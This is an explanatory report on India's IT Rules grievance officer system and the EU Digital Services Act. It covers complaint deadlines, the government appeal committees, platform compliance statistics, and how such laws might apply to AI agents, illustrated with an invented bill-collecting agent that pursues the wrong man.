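# Grievance Officer Laws and Accountability for AI Agents

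## What is a grievance officer law?

A grievance officer law requires companies that run online services to appoint someone to receive complaints from the public. The best-known examples also give the state a person it can call, send court papers to, or punish. The title "grievance officer" comes from India, where companies must publicly name the officer, who decides complaints as well as receiving them.

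India and the European Union supply the two main models. The Government of India issued its *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules*, or IT Rules, in 2021 under the Information Technology Act of 2000. The EU's model is the *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. The DSA has no officer with the title "grievance officer". It spreads similar work over contact channels, complaint systems and representatives, so a comparison has to start from the work each law requires.

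### Four jobs

Someone has to read complaints, such as one from a woman whose photograph a stranger has posted, and decide what the company will do about them. Someone has to respond when the police or a regulator call, and someone has to accept orders and official notices so that a company headquartered on another continent cannot claim it never received them. Someone also has to bear the punishment if the company breaks the rules. In principle, one person could do all of this.

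India's requirements depend on an intermediary's size. Every intermediary, even a small discussion forum, must publish the name and contact details of a grievance officer, who decides complaints and must receive and acknowledge orders from courts and the government. A social media platform with more than five million registered users in India must fill three roles with residents of the country. A resident grievance officer takes complaints, and a nodal contact person coordinates with law enforcement 24 hours a day. A chief compliance officer, who must be a senior employee, is responsible for the company's compliance with the law and is personally liable in proceedings over users' content for failing to ensure that the company meets its duties. The rules bar the chief compliance officer, but not the resident grievance officer, from also serving as the nodal contact.

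The DSA assigns most of the same work to channels and legal entities.

| Job | India's IT Rules | EU's DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding users' complaints | Grievance officer, named publicly; on large platforms, an employee resident in India | The platform's internal complaint system; no named person |
| Answering to government | On large platforms, the nodal contact person | A point of contact for authorities; also the legal representative, if the company has no establishment in the EU |
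| Accepting legal papers | Grievance officer; large platforms also publish a postal address in India | The company, or its legal representative if it has no establishment in the EU |
| Bearing punishment | The company; on large platforms, also the chief compliance officer | The company; also its legal representative, if it has one |

The sharpest difference for the public is that India requires a published name, while the DSA requires that users have a contact which is not wholly automated. Article 12, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services*, obliges a service to designate a single point of contact for its users and to offer them a choice of means of communication, "which shall not solely rely on automated tools". Users must therefore be able to reach a human, but the service does not have to tell them who it is. Hipolink's *EU Digital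 Services Act (DSA) Contact Information* page (2025), for example, gives one email address for the European Commission, the national authorities and the platform's users, with no person's name.

The EU does require a company that serves Europeans from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative in a member state and publish the representative's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Authorities can address their decisions to the representative instead of the company, and can hold the representative liable if the company does not comply. The post therefore covers three of the four jobs, but not the one that matters most to an ordinary complainant, because the representative is there to deal with authorities and has no duty to decide users' complaints. The representative can also be a law firm rather than an individual.

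### Intermediaries and safe harbour

Both laws apply to intermediaries, meaning services that store or pass on other people's content. *On the legality and constitutionality of the Information Technology … Rules, 2021* (Sarkar, Grover and colleagues, 2021) quotes the Indian statute's broad definition, which includes telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online payment sites, auction sites and cyber cafes. The DSA covers services that carry data, store it temporarily or host it, and places heavier duties on online platforms, which also spread their users' content to the public.

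These services keep safe harbour, which is legal immunity for content that users post, only while they meet set conditions. Suppose somebody falsely writes on a social network that a bakery has rats, and the bakery loses half its customers. The baker can sue the author for defamation, but whether she can also sue the network depends on safe harbour. Under section 79 of the Indian Act, the network is immune if it did not initiate the post, choose who received it or alter the text, and if it observed "due diligence". The government defines due diligence in the IT Rules, which include the duty to have a grievance officer. A network that neglects those duties loses its immunity, but the baker must still prove that it committed defamation under ordinary law.

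India and the EU also differ on what counts as knowledge that a post is illegal. In India, a court order or a notice from an authorised government agency obliges the network to take the post down. The baker's complaint to the grievance officer does not, although the officer must still deal with it. (The 2021 list of things that platforms must tell users not to post included "libellous" material until the government dropped the word in October 2022, but a court can still order removal for defamation.) In the EU, a user's notice can count as knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the post as illegal without a detailed legal examination. The baker's notice probably would not qualify, because the network cannot easily find out whether there were rats.

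### The post dates from 2011

India created the public grievance officer in 2011, ten years before the rules that made the post well known. Rule 3(11) of the intermediary guidelines issued on 11 April 2011, available in the World Intellectual Property Organization's legal database, required every intermediary to publish the name and contact details of a grievance officer, who had one month to redress a complaint. The guidelines did not require a chief compliance officer or residence in India, and they provided no appeal.

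The earlier rules opened the complaint channel to users and to "any victim" who suffered because of what somebody else did with the service, so a person with no account could complain. The 2021 rules keep this with the phrase "a user or a victim". The DSA has a similar result. Its point of contact is for users, but anyone may notify a host of content that they consider illegal.

When the government replaced the guidelines in 2021, it justified the new rules partly by saying that ordinary users had no robust way to register a complaint and have it resolved within a defined time. PIB's *Government notifies Information Technology … Rules 2021* (2021), a release from the government's Press Information Bureau, makes this claim even though a rule had set a one-month deadline since 2011. The release contains no figures on how the earlier officers had performed, but by the government's account, users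 still lacked a reliable way to complain after a decade in which officers' names had been published.

The new rules shortened the deadline to fifteen days, and an amendment in force since 20 February 2026 shortened it to seven, according to Vikaspedia's page on the *Amendment Rules*. Since 2022, the rules have also provided for appeals to a government committee. The heavier duties for large platforms took effect three months after publication. They applied to all five services that PIB listed, which by its count ranged from Twitter, with 17.5 million Indian users, to WhatsApp, with 530 million.

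Some questioned whether the government had the power to do this. Sarkar and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, pointed out that Parliament had treated all intermediaries as a single class and had allowed ministers only to prescribe guidelines on due diligence. They agreed that big platforms deserve different treatment from small ones, but argued that Parliament would have to amend the Act to add the extra obligations. Advisers in India's law ministry had raised a similar doubt before the rules came out.

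### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with little step-by-step human approval. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, does not separately define the term among the 68 definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Agents fall under the broader definition of an AI system, which covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy". The Act does define the companies involved with the system.

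Suppose a car repair garage subscribes to an AI agent that chases unpaid bills. The agent reads the garage's accounts, looks up phone numbers and sends increasingly firm reminders, without anyone at the garage approving each one. It matches an overdue bill to the wrong man, who has the same name as the debtor. He receives eleven demands in a week, and then the agent writes to his employer.

The software company that developed the agent and sells it is the provider. If it built the agent on another developer's language model, that developer is the model's provider. The garage is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work and under its own authority. The man is an affected third party, meaning someone harmed by an agent without being a customer or user of whoever runs it. Recital 13 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, notes that the use of an AI system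 may affect persons other than the deployer.

Suppose the garage's owner goes home and uses the same agent to collect her friends' shares of the cost of a holiday house. She is now a private operator, an individual who runs an agent for personal purposes. A wrong number would still bring a stranger the same messages, but the owner's legal position has changed. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", and Article 2 repeats the exemption for individuals. Both passages remain in the version in force since July 2026, as Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The limits of the exemption are hard to draw, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic analysis of the Act's categories, identifies them as needing careful interpretation. For example, an owner who rents the holiday house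 to paying guests for three weeks a year, and has the agent chase them for deposits, could argue either way.

The man with eleven demands on his phone has a further difficulty. The garage is not an intermediary, because it was sending its own demands rather than storing or passing on other people's content. The phone company that delivered them is an intermediary, so it would need a grievance officer in India and a point of contact in the EU. Neither law requires the garage, which set the agent going, to provide any of the posts or channels in the table above.

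### Hearing a complaint and paying for harm

People who demand "accountability" for an agent may mean a duty to hear complaints or liability for harm. A duty to hear complaints is a duty of conduct, which requires a company to receive, consider and answer complaints on time. Liability for harm requires it to make good a loss, usually in money, or to suffer a penalty. A company can have either obligation without the other.

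In India, a social network with its safe harbour intact must acknowledge and decide the baker's complaint, but it owes her nothing for the lost customers. Its grievance officer may read the complaint carefully, reject it, and still have done what the rules require. The person who wrote the post may owe the baker substantial damages, but no law requires him to have a process for handling complaints.

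In India, a platform that fails in its complaint duties loses its immunity from suits over its users' posts, so ignoring complainants could expose it to far more liability than any single complaint would. Under the DSA, a service without a proper point of contact has broken the regulation and risks a fine, but it does not lose its immunity for that reason.

Punishment also differs from compensation. If an Indian court convicts a chief compliance officer, or a European regulator fines a platform, the baker receives no money. The officer's personal liability exists to make the company follow the law, and any benefit to the baker is indirect.

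Legislators have the same choice with AI agents. They could require the garage to name a person who must answer the wrongly pursued man within a week, and leave the law of damages unchanged. He would get a reply and probably an end to the messages, but no compensation for the trouble with his employer. Or they could make the garage liable for whatever its agent does, without requiring it to name a contact person. He would then have a strong claim, but might need a lawyer to get his first answer.

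## How does a complaint move through India's system?

Anyone in India who objects to something on an online service complains first to the company's grievance officer, and can then appeal to a government panel, the Grievance Appellate Committee (GAC). The company's deadline depends on the subject of the complaint, and since February 2026 it has been two hours for some images.

### The deadlines

Rule 3(2) of the IT Rules requires the grievance officer to acknowledge each complaint within 24 hours and then resolve it within a fixed period. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) shortened most of these time limits in its *Information Technology … Amendment Rules, 2026*.

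| What the company receives | Limit until 19 February 2026 | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about an intimate or impersonating image | 24 hours to remove it | 2 hours to remove it |
| Request to remove content on most of the grounds listed in Rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |
| Court order or official notice to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
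| Any complaint, for acknowledgement only | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Accounts of the amendment differ on what the cut from 72 hours to 36 covers. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, gives 36 hours as the limit for "urgent cases". The notified text contains no test of urgency. It replaces "seventy-two hours" in the first proviso to Rule 3(2)(a)(i), and in the Government of India's consolidated rules that proviso concerns requests to remove things that users must not post. The list of such things in Rule 3(1)(b) includes obscenity, invasion of privacy, harm to children, deliberate falsehood, impersonation, threats to national security and malicious code. (Thirty-six hours was also the old limit for official orders, which may explain some of the muddle.)

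The officer has seven days, rather than 36 hours, for three grounds on that list: content that belongs to somebody else, content that infringes copyright or another intellectual property right, and content that breaks any law in force. These complaints often depend on documents or legal advice, which is a fair reason to allow longer, but the time limits don't match the difficulty of the complaints very closely. The officer would have to check the same facts whether the baker whose rival invented a story about rats called the post a deliberate falsehood, which has a 36-hour limit, or defamation, which has a seven-day limit.

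Rule 3(2)(b) deals separately with images that expose someone's private areas, show them nude or in a sexual act, or impersonate them, including by morphing. If the person shown, or someone acting for them, complains about an image that appears at first sight to be of this kind, the company has two hours to take all reasonable steps to remove it. The baker's complaint only requires the company to make a decision.

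### A faked image, hour by hour

In an invented case, Asha, a physiotherapist in Nagpur, learns at 9 p.m. on a Monday that someone has used an AI tool to put her face on the body of a woman in underwear and posted the result on a social network with 40 million Indian users. She pastes the link into the network's complaint form and explains that the picture is a fake of her.

The network has until 11 p.m. to take down the picture. Under the old rule, it would have had until 9 p.m. on Tuesday, and patients and strangers could have saved copies by then. After removing the picture, the network must keep a copy and the related records for 180 days so that investigators can use them.

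The grievance officer has until 9 p.m. on Tuesday to acknowledge the complaint, 22 hours after the removal deadline, because MeitY shortened the period for removal but not the one for acknowledgement. Since the network has more than five million users in India, Rule 4 also requires it to send the complaint to a resident grievance officer, give Asha a ticket number to track it and, as far as is reasonable, give her reasons for what it did. A small forum would not have to give her a ticket number or reasons, but it would have the same two hours for removal.

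Suppose a reviewer at the network compares the picture with Asha's profile photograph, wrongly decides that it probably shows somebody else, and leaves it up. Her complaint is also a request for removal on grounds of privacy and impersonation, so the resident grievance officer must resolve it by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. He refuses it at 8:30. The seven-day limit, which ends the following Monday, would matter only if she had also complained about something else, such as the network's failure to suspend the account.

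Under Rule 3A, Asha has 30 days to appeal to the GAC. She files on Saturday, and the whole procedure is online. The committee must try to decide within 30 calendar days, by the Monday five weeks after she first complained. If she wins, the network must comply and publish a report of its compliance on its website, but the rule sets no deadline for this. The rule also gives the committee no power to fine the network or award Asha money.

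One wrong decision can therefore keep the picture up for five weeks, and silence from the network could keep it up longer. The Grievance Appellate Committee tells users on its website to appeal within 30 days of a decision, or if the company has not responded within 30 days. The 30-day wait for a response made some sense when a company had fifteen days to decide. Now, if the network ignored Asha's complaint, she could not appeal until four weeks after its deadline, and the committee might then take another month.

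The same page might put her off appealing at all. According to the page, the committee does not handle "cybercrime" cases, which should go to a police helpline and portal, and publishing a faked intimate picture may well be a crime. Rule 3A has no such exclusion and lets any person aggrieved by a grievance officer's decision appeal. The sensible reading is that the police pursue the man who posted the picture while the committee reviews the network's refusal to remove it, but the page does not explain this.

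Going to the police may also be quicker. If a police officer of at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General, specially authorised by the government, notifies the network that the picture is unlawful, the network has three hours to remove it. The same deadline applies to a court order. Asha would first have to persuade the police or a judge to act. If investigators want information that could identify the man, the network has up to 72 hours to supply it, a limit the amendment did not change. The amendment does require services with AI image tools to warn users that unlawful fakes may lead to their identity being disclosed to the victim.

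### What a missed deadline costs

An intermediary that misses any of these deadlines loses safe harbour, and Rule 7 makes it liable to punishment under any applicable law, including the national criminal code. The rules set no fine. Like the baker, Asha would still have to prove in court that the network itself had committed a wrong.

It is unclear how much immunity the network would lose. Read literally, Rule 7 removes it from the intermediary as a whole, so one picture left up for three hours would expose the network to lawsuits over anything its 40 million users had posted. A court might instead limit the loss to that picture, which would be far more proportionate. The government took the broad view in 2021, arguing that Twitter had lost its protection by not filling the required positions. A company's lawyers have to plan for the broad reading even if they think a judge would reject it.

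Outsiders cannot easily see whether a company is meeting the deadlines. Rule 4 requires large platforms to publish monthly reports of the complaints they received, the action they took, and the number of items they removed after searching with automated tools. The reports do not have to include how long the platforms took to act, so a network that regularly needed nine hours to remove intimate images could file complete reports without revealing the delay.

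The rules treat a company much more leniently for removing too much than for removing too little. It may lose its safe harbour if it wrongly keeps a fake, but not if it wrongly deletes a cartoon. The 2021 rules already gave companies some reassurance that deleting posts would not count as altering content, which would cost them their safe harbour, and the amendment extends this to removals with automated tools. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, the ministry's published answers to common questions, explains that this lets companies act against unlawful AI-made content without fear of losing safe harbour.

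### Who sits on the appeal committee

The central government appoints all three members of each committee, a chairperson and two full-time members. One member holds the seat because of an official position, and the other two must be "independent", which the rules do not define. Rule 3A does not list qualifications for members or protect them from removal. It also does not require the committee to hear the person whose post is in dispute, but it allows the committee to seek help from experts.

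When the government set up the first three committees in January 2023, it appointed a serving official to chair each one. The chairs came from the home ministry's cybercrime centre, the information and broadcasting ministry, and MeitY. The other six members were retired police, naval and railway officers and former technology executives, and none of the nine members was a judge.

Critics objected before the committees had heard a case. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, argued in 2022 that the change would make officials the arbiters of what Indians may post. Critics worry that the government has an interest in many disputes about speech. A committee of its appointees can order a platform to remove a post that criticises a minister, or decline to restore one, without the minister or the police having to go to court.

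The government replies that courts are slow and expensive. Before 2022, a user who disagreed with a grievance officer could only sue, and hardly anybody will hire a lawyer to get one account restored. Appealing to the committee is cheap and takes little more than filling in a form. The committee aims to decide within a month, and users can still go to court.

That is a good argument for having a quick appeal, but it does not explain why the government should choose the people who decide it. Parliament could have created an equally quick body with judges on it, or with members whom ministers could not replace. The objection is weaker in Asha's case, because the government has no reason to favour either side and a retired police officer can judge whether the face is hers. It is stronger when a user appeals because a platform took down his post at a ministry's request. The chief of the home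 ministry's cybercrime centre chaired one of the first committees, and the centre also runs Sahyog, a portal that *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (IANS, 2026) describes as a central channel for removal notices.

In 2023 the Indian government amended the IT Rules to let its own fact-checking unit label posts about the central government's business as fake or misleading. The Bombay High Court struck down the amendment in September 2024. The decision did not concern the GAC, which hears appeals from users rather than choosing which posts to review, so it is at most an indication of how a court might view the committee's handling of political posts.

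Rule 3A provides no further appeal, so a party that loses before the committee can challenge the decision only by asking a High Court to review it. They then face the cost and delay that the committee was supposed to spare them.

### How much judgement fits into two hours

According to Singh, officials defend the shorter limits on the grounds that 36 hours was too slow once a post had gone viral. This argument is strong for intimate images, because a network can restore a harmless photograph the next day if it removed it by mistake, but nobody can recall the copies of a naked fake that people saved overnight.

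The main worry is that a company cannot judge complaints properly at that speed. Singh expects platforms to rely on automated systems and remove lawful parody, satire and political comment, and thinks smaller platforms will struggle most. Looking at the content takes only a minute or two, but the company needs someone awake at the right hour who reads the right language and can tell whether the complainant is really the person shown. Suppose a politician uses Asha's form to complain about a cartoon with his face on a clown's body. He can argue that it is a morphed image that impersonates him, and the network has two hours to decide whether it is a joke. Deleting it is the safe choice because of the possible consequences under Rule 7.

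The rules do not require a person to make that decision. Rule 3(2)(a) obliges the grievance officer to resolve complaints, but the two-hour duty in Rule 3(2)(b) falls on the company, which may use software. Rule 4 requires human oversight, including periodic reviews, of the automated tools that large platforms use to find images of rape and child abuse, but it does not require a human to see each removal.

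A company could use this gap by automatically hiding a disputed picture within two hours and having the grievance officer review it properly within 36, restoring it if the complaint was unfounded. The rules permit this, and for private images it seems to me a decent answer to the critics.

 It works less well for political speech, where a post restored after the vote it was about has lost most of its point.

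Official orders leave the company even less to decide. In the ministry's example, a notice about a deceptive AI video arrives at 11 a.m. and the company must comply by 2 p.m. Three hours is enough time to check that the notice is genuine and gives reasons, but hardly enough to contest it, so the government has to judge the content before it sends the notice. An amendment in force since 15 November 2025 added safeguards meant to make such removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable", in the words of Digital India, a government programme. The 2026 amendment requires written authorisation for the officers who send notices, but it also lets a police force have more than one such officer.

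Users often learn little about why a post was removed. Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why* describes a Delhi man whose Instagram video about caste and a women's reservation bill became unavailable, with no clear reason and no word on who had requested the removal. It also reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025. The three-hour limit took effect during that half-year, but there was also a wave of protests, and the total does not show how many removals were mistaken or how many the deadline caused. The government says most takedowns over the past two years concerned financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, found that most of the content taken down after the protests was political.

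### Changes since February

The deadlines have not changed since 20 February. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), issued six days later, only correct references to criminal statutes. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), dated 30 March, proposes a larger change. The draft adds a new Rule 3(4) that would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's written advisories, guidelines and codes of practice. Compliance would become part of due diligence, so a company that ignored an advisory would risk its safe harbour. In August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the draft.

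The ministry calls the changes "clarificatory and procedural", and under the draft every instruction would have to state its legal basis and be consistent with the Act. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups and academics, disagrees. Its *GNI Statement on Indias Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* warns that platforms would treat an administrative preference like a lawful order and remove too much. But advisories can also help users. On 2 December, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported an advisory that asks platforms to show affected users the government notices behind removals, except blocking orders under section 69A of the Act. Unless the draft rule takes effect, a platform can disregard that request and keep its safe harbour.

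## Do people who complain in India get a remedy?

Some people who complain get a remedy. The government's appeal committees gave relief in nearly half of the appeals they had closed by January 2025. But very few complainants appeal, and the main evidence about the rest is the monthly reports in which large platforms count the complaints they receive and their own responses.

### What the platforms count

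In April 2026, WhatsApp received 19,189 complaints from users in India and took action on 486 accounts, about one for every forty complaints, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies*. Roughly half of the complaints (9,421) asked WhatsApp to lift an account ban. Another 9,103 were general requests for support, many of which may have needed an answer rather than action. Only 211 concerned safety.

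The figures for Meta and Google are older. The Facebook figures come from IANS's *Meta receives 47,538 reports via Indian grievance mechanism for FB, Insta*, and the Google figures come from Tech Observer, an Indian technology news site.

| Service | Month | Complaints received | What the company did, by its own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | April 2026 | 19,189 | Took action on 486 accounts |
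| Facebook | September 2024 | 33,422 | Acted on 8,517 after review; offered self-help tools for 21,496 |
| Google (YouTube and other services) | December 2021 | 31,497 | Removed 94,173 items |

WhatsApp counts an account as "actioned" both when it bans the account after a complaint and when it restores one it had banned, according to DT Next, a Chennai newspaper. The share of complaints it acts on is therefore not a success rate. WhatsApp acted on 11 of 12,782 complaints in March 2024 and, according to the broadcaster NDTV, on 1,001 of 23,596 in June 2025. The increase could mean that WhatsApp began to correct more of its mistakes or that it began to make more of them.

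Google removed three items for every complaint because a complaint can list many web addresses, and Google counts each address separately. Most of these removals have little to do with people like Asha. TechStory reported that copyright claims accounted for 98.9% of removals in May 2021, and that Google removed only two items for graphic sexual content that month.

Meta gives some complaints a specialised review and responds to others by offering the user a tool, such as one for recovering a hacked account. In September 2024 it reviewed only about 36% of the Facebook complaints it received, and it acted on 71% of those. For the rest, it counted how many times it offered a tool, whether or not the tool solved the problem.

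The reported rate of action on complaints can depend heavily on what counts as action. Outlook Business' *Facebook Took Action On About A Quarter Of Individual Grievances* reported that Instagram acted on 40% of the 16,267 complaints it received in May 2023. More than half of those actions were offers of tools, and Instagram acted after review on only 2,671 complaints, or 16%. It offered a tool in about half of the cases in which people complained of content showing them partly nude or in a sexual act. Instagram did not break down the 2,671 by subject, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of those people got the content removed.

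The reports also give no measure of accuracy. Devadasan (2022), writing on the Indian technology policy site MediaNama, made this point about content that platforms remove on their own initiative. Google's report showed that its automated tools had removed 338,938 items in a month, but not how many of those removals were mistakes. The same objection applies to complaints. When WhatsApp refuses thousands of ban appeals in a month, its report would look the same whether those users were scammers or had been banned by mistake.

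Comparing companies is even harder. Kieran Maynard's *India IT Rules Compliance Reports*, a dataset of filings from eight services since 2021, includes a warning that its figures are not comparable across sections and mix exact counts, rounded counts and percentages.

The Internet Governance and Policy Project (IGAP) made the most systematic study. According to BestMediaInfo, IGAP assessed the reporting of nine services, including Facebook, YouTube and the Indian networks ShareChat and Koo, between June 2021 and December 2023, and compared India's requirements with the DSA's. The study's lead author, Rakesh Maheshwari, had been a senior director in the ministry's cyber laws division. Facebook and YouTube published fairly full reports, but LinkedIn and Koo published so little that IGAP found it hard to judge whether they were following the rules.

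IGAP also found that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter ran a global complaint system alongside the Indian one, which confused users and made the data inconsistent. Complaints made through the ordinary "report" button under a post may therefore be missing from the Indian figures. IGAP recommended a uniform disclosure format with more detail on complaints and on Indian languages. That would make the companies easier to compare, but a study of disclosures cannot establish whether complainants were right or what happened to them afterwards.

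### Two verdicts from the summer of 2022

About a year after the heavier duties for large platforms took effect, the government and a group of researchers assessed the grievance officers within weeks of each other and reached different conclusions.

In June 2022, the government proposed the appeal committees, saying that grievance officers often failed to deal with complaints. It was arguing for a body whose members it would appoint, and Chronicle India's *Grievance Appellate Committee* traces the proposal to repeated disputes with platforms over content moderation, including Twitter's blocking of accounts that belonged to news websites, actors and political workers. Still, an interviewee quoted in *The Grievance Appellate Committee*, by the Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in), described a similar problem, recalling that cases over deleted accounts were piling up in the courts because the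 companies had not replied to users.

A month after the proposal, *IT Rules, 2021* (Shreya and Tiwari, 2022) reported that several civil society groups and organisations for the safety of women and children had found the companies more responsive since the rules set fixed deadlines. The Dialogue, a think tank, carried out the study with the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body. This part of the study drew on 70 people and organisations, 27 of them intermediaries, and most of the research was done through video interviews.

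The industry's role should make readers cautious about much of the study. It recommends abolishing the personal liability of compliance officers and raising the threshold for a large platform, both of which would suit IAMAI's members. The praise for deadlines is more credible because it came from outside the industry and did not serve the sponsor's interests. But it is an impression, and the study does not report how many groups shared it. A child safety organisation that deals with Facebook every week may also get quicker answers than a physiotherapist in Nagpur complaining for the first time.

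Both verdicts could be right, because a company can acknowledge every complaint within 24 hours, decide it on time and still get it wrong. The complainant would then need somewhere to appeal.

### How many people appeal

The GAC began taking appeals on 1 March 2023. *Grievance Redressal by Social Media Intermediaries* (2024), a written answer to parliament by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, gives the totals for the GAC's first sixteen months. *Grievance Appellate Committee workshop organised by MeitY to enhance grievance redressal framework* (2025), a ministry release reprinted in India Bureaucracy, gives the totals for January 2025. SFLC.in collected the latest totals.

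| Up to | Appeals received | Appeals closed | New appeals per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | 1,065 | 937 | 67 (since March 2023) |
| 8 January 2025 | 2,322 | 2,081 | About 200 |
| 26 November 2025 | 5,989 | 5,815 | About 350 |

Use of the committees has clearly grown, though not quite as the ministry described. Its January 2025 release gave a second-year average of more than 300 appeals a month. At that rate, the committees would have received over 3,000 appeals in the ten months from March 2024 alone, but they had received only 2,322 since they opened. The monthly figure may describe the busiest months.

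The same release reported relief in 980 appeals, or 47% of those closed by then. That is a high rate for people whom a company had already refused or ignored. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules, so the rate does not show how often grievance officers are wrong overall. SFLC.in's November total did not include a new count of relief, so the outcomes of the 3,734 appeals that the committees closed between January and November 2025 are unknown.

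The committees receive far fewer appeals than platforms receive complaints. In June 2025, WhatsApp received 16,069 ban appeals and took action on 756 of the accounts, leaving more than 15,000 people without a favourable result. The committees were then receiving about 350 appeals a month against all platforms combined.

Many of the 15,000 probably deserved their bans, since WhatsApp closes millions of Indian accounts a month to fight spam and fraud. A spammer has little reason to appeal to a government committee, especially one that asks him to prove his identity. An interviewee told SFLC.in that the government had required verification through Aadhaar, the national identity number, because it expected an overwhelming number of appeals, but fewer came than it expected. The interviewee thought that people might not know about the committees, might find the process slow, or might have fewer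 problems than the government had expected, and called the system underused and quite costly to run.

Lack of awareness seems to be only part of the explanation. According to the ministry, around 10,000 people had registered on the committees' website by January 2025, but they had filed only 2,322 appeals. Some of the others may have discovered that they had to go to the grievance officer first, and some may have got their accounts back in the meantime.

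### SFLC.in's four appeals

SFLC.in also tested the system by filing appeals. In the two that succeeded, the user got back what the platform had taken away, but the committee apparently gave no reasoned decision.

One case concerned a YouTuber whom SFLC.in calls SH. On 22 March 2025, his channel received six copyright strikes at once, and YouTube did not tell him which passages were at issue. YouTube rejected his counter-notification, and its support staff later told him that his postal address had been incomplete. When he tried to send the full address, the website refused it because YouTube had already reviewed his case. YouTube then terminated the channel. SFLC.in took over the case in May, wrote to YouTube and the claimant, and complained to the grievance officer, without result. It appealed to the GAC on 20 June. Four days later the channel was back, with no strikes and the advertising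 money SH had already earned.

SFLC.in credits the GAC with this result but describes no order. Its table of cases records only that YouTube restored the channel immediately after the appeal. The appeal probably prompted someone at the company to review the case properly for the first time in three months. People familiar with the system told SFLC.in that platforms often restore an account or channel within fifteen days of an appeal, "with or without an accompanying order". SH had also asked for compensation for the income he lost while the channel was down, but the committee has no power to award it.

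The other success involved an account that WhatsApp had blocked without giving a reason. The company restored it after SFLC.in appealed, but the group never received a decision.

The remaining two appeals concerned one Google account, which Google had blocked over content on a YouTube channel that the client had not created. SFLC.in first appealed against Gmail, and the committee rejected the case because it considered Gmail a service provider and not an intermediary. This seems to conflict with the Act, which defines intermediaries broadly enough to include telecom companies and web hosts. When SFLC.in appealed again, the committee replied that the complaint was outside its remit and recommended "appropriate channels" without naming any.

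Four appeals, all prepared by a legal organisation, cannot establish a success rate. They also cover only one kind of grievance, since each client wanted something restored. A person like Asha wants the company to take something down, and a platform may be less willing to do that in response to an appeal. SFLC.in has since taken up such cases, and *The Grievance Appellate Committee* (Saumya, 2026) describes SFLC.in's challenges to hate speech.

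Other users have waited longer than SH. The Students' Federation of India appealed on 12 August 2026 against the blocking of its Instagram account. Jha reports in *Delhi High Court asks Centre to decide SFI's plea* that the committee had still not decided the appeal on 24 September, 43 days later, when the court asked it to do so. Under the rules, the committee should try to decide appeals within thirty days.

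### Whether platforms obey

The ministry's January 2025 release listed "active compliance by digital intermediaries with GAC orders" among the committees' achievements. But one of SFLC.in's interviewees said that "the orders of GAC are not honoured by the Platforms".

The companies' figures support the ministry. WhatsApp reported complying with all 25 orders it received in April 2026. According to DT Next, Meta reported the same for 39 orders in March 2024. SFLC.in does not name the interviewee or give an example of an order that a platform ignored. However, the interviewee knew enough about the committees' origins, costs and identity checks to suggest some inside knowledge, and the ministry supplied no compliance figures. When members of parliament asked in 2024 whether the large platforms had complied with the new grievance system, the minister of state gave the history of the rules and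 the number of appeals but did not answer the question.

The two accounts may describe different companies. The figures from WhatsApp and Meta cover only the Meta group, so they don't show how YouTube, X or a small Indian app responds. The two accounts may also reflect different ideas of compliance. In *Reepak Kansal v. Union of India* (Delhi High Court, 2026), three lawyers went to court after WhatsApp banned their accounts. By the hearing, WhatsApp had lifted the bans, but the lawyers complained that they could not access their old data. WhatsApp could consider the matter closed, but a lawyer who had lost years of client messages would disagree.

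The judge accepted that the lawyers' grievance might not have been fully resolved, and told them to take it to the grievance officer and then to the GAC. He noted that an earlier bench had refused to accept that the GAC was an ineffective remedy. Users who go straight to the High Court may therefore be sent back to the start of the complaint process, which makes the quality of the GACs' work more important.

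### What the committees do not publish

SFLC.in used India's freedom of information law to ask the ministry for the committees' reasoned orders, the names of the platforms that people had appealed against, and the reasons the orders were not public. The ministry answered that its Cyber Laws Division did not maintain the orders or the list of platforms, and that it had no record of why the orders were not public. It directed the group to the GAC website for the number of appeals. SFLC.in has appealed against the response.

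Without the orders, the 980 cases of relief are difficult to interpret, because relief for one person can be a loss for another. News Arena India's *Dhruv Rathee’s YouTube video withheld in India, Google tells HC* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google told the Delhi High Court it had withheld a video by the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee from viewers in India because of a GAC order. The video had allegedly hurt religious sentiments. The committees' totals do not separate cases like this from SH's, so nobody can tell how often they restore speech and how often they remove it. Nobody can check how they treat users whose posts a platform removed at the government's request either, although Surya and Usmani's figures point to a huge rise in restrictions in 2026.

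The number of closed appeals also includes cases that the committee never decided on their merits. *GAC Can't Reject Account Suspension Appeals Due to Lack of Information* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Delhi High Court held that the GAC cannot dispose of a user's appeal merely because the platform has not supplied information. *Hijacked, Then Terminated* (Bansal, 2026) describes an appeal involving Meta that the committee had closed without considering its merits, and which the court restored on 9 October. Closing an appeal because the platform has not supplied information rewards the platform for not responding. The 5,815 closed appeals may include anywhere from a handful to hundreds of such cases.

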